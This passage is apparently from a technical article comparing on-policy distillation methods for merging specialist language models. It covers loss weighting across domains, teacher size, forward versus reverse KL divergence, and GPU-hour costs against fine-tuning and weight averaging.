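These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists averaged 73.67 points and the starting model 70.10, a gain of 3.57 points, so the jump from 30.0% to 97.0% of that gain is 2.4 points.

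Averaging the loss over all tokens implicitly sets priorities among domains, because a domain's share of training then depends on how much text it produces instead of how many prompts it has. *Open-MOPD* (2026) also found this. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, responses were about 5,400 tokens long for agentic business tasks and about 1,100 for perception, so an agentic prompt counted roughly five times as much. Beam's loss also averages over all tokens, so each of its long coding sessions carries more weight than a short safety answer.

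The teacher's size also affects how much of its gain the student recovers. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following and database tasks. On-policy distillation recovered 97% of the gains of teachers the same size as the student, and 77% of the larger gains of teachers with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the larger teachers' responses recovered 93%, but the student lost 9.2 points on other tasks, compared with 2.3 for on-policy distillation.

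*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that on-policy distillation is sensitive to a mismatch between teacher and student. Such a mismatch can do more harm than leaving the student's learning incomplete. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* describes a 2026 experiment in which a student learned its teacher's preferences faithfully and still got worse. Training concentrated on the student responses that the teacher rated most highly, and these included pathological ones.

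### Forward or reverse KL?

SMOPD did better with the forward KL, while Liang and colleagues lost more than half of their gain by switching to it. The two divergences penalise different errors. Suppose the target gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. As the student's probability for the second token approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL stays below 0.7. The forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teachers might write, while the reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one good option.

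Coverage is useful in SMOPD, where two teachers score the same response and each may favour tokens to which the other gives little probability. In Liang and colleagues' setting, each prompt has one specialist whose preferences differ considerably from the student's, and the forward KL spread the student's probability over too many of the specialist's candidate tokens.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, found a similar problem when they fine-tuned one model on pooled responses from four experts, which also minimises a forward KL. On a customer-service task, their 30-billion-parameter expert succeeded in all four attempts 76.4% of the time. The student scored 74.7% when trained on that expert alone, but only 65.8% when trained on all four. A second phase of on-policy training with the reverse KL raised the four-expert student's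 score to 74.7%.

SMOPD's comparison of forward and reverse KL doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the forward version used up to 16 tokens at each position and the reverse version used only the one the student wrote. When Liang and colleagues restricted training to the student's token without changing the direction, the recovered gain fell from 91.3% to 72.6%. SMOPD's worse results with the reverse KL may therefore come partly from using less of the teachers' information.

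### What the extra training costs

SMOPD needs one training run for each reward's teacher and another for the student. On the smaller tool-calling model, each run took 150 steps, so the complete procedure took 450, compared with 150 for GDPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, SMOPD took 198 steps and GDPO took 66. The teachers also have to score every response during the merge. The published comparisons give the baselines the same number of steps as the student alone, so they don't show what GDPO would achieve with three times the training. MO-MPO avoids the additional runs because its improved policies are temporary tables of weights.

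Distillation is expensive even when the teachers already exist. Xie and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on responses that the teachers had written and that had passed a correctness check. They tuned the learning rate for each method separately. On Qwen3-8B, using two sets of three teachers, the results were:

| Teachers | Method | Gain recovered (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
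| Mathematics, instructions, databases | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 26 |
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | On-policy distillation | 97.9 | 383 |
| Three agentic tasks | Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 18 |
| Three agentic tasks | On-policy distillation | 99.3 | 416 |

On-policy distillation used 14.8 and 23.1 times as much compute as fine-tuning on the teachers' responses, for practically the same result. The student has to generate new responses throughout training, which took up at least 86% of each step. The figures leave out the compute needed to generate the teachers' responses, but developers only do that once and can reuse the responses in later runs.

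Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons. In each one, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank once they tuned the fine-tuning baseline and filtered its data. This casts doubt on part of the lead that Ma and colleagues reported, although their study was not one of the four. The question remains open for large models, because Xie and colleagues' students had at most 8 billion parameters and Reflection found that fine-tuning alone did not recover the performance of Beam's experts.

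The first stage of Liang and colleagues' merge took 550 GPU-hours and the second took 35, not counting the training of the six specialists. Averaging weights takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In Xie and colleagues' tests, careful weight merging recovered 99% of the gains on the 8-billion-parameter model but only 87% on the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

In the same tests, joint reinforcement learning on all three domains, without separate teachers, recovered between 92% and 104% of the specialists' gains, depending on the model and tasks. Each prompt had only its own domain's reward, so the comparison doesn't cover cases where rewards conflict on one response. Companies also have organisational reasons to use separate teachers. Teams can train them in parallel, each with its own methods, and a failed run in one domain doesn't affect the others.
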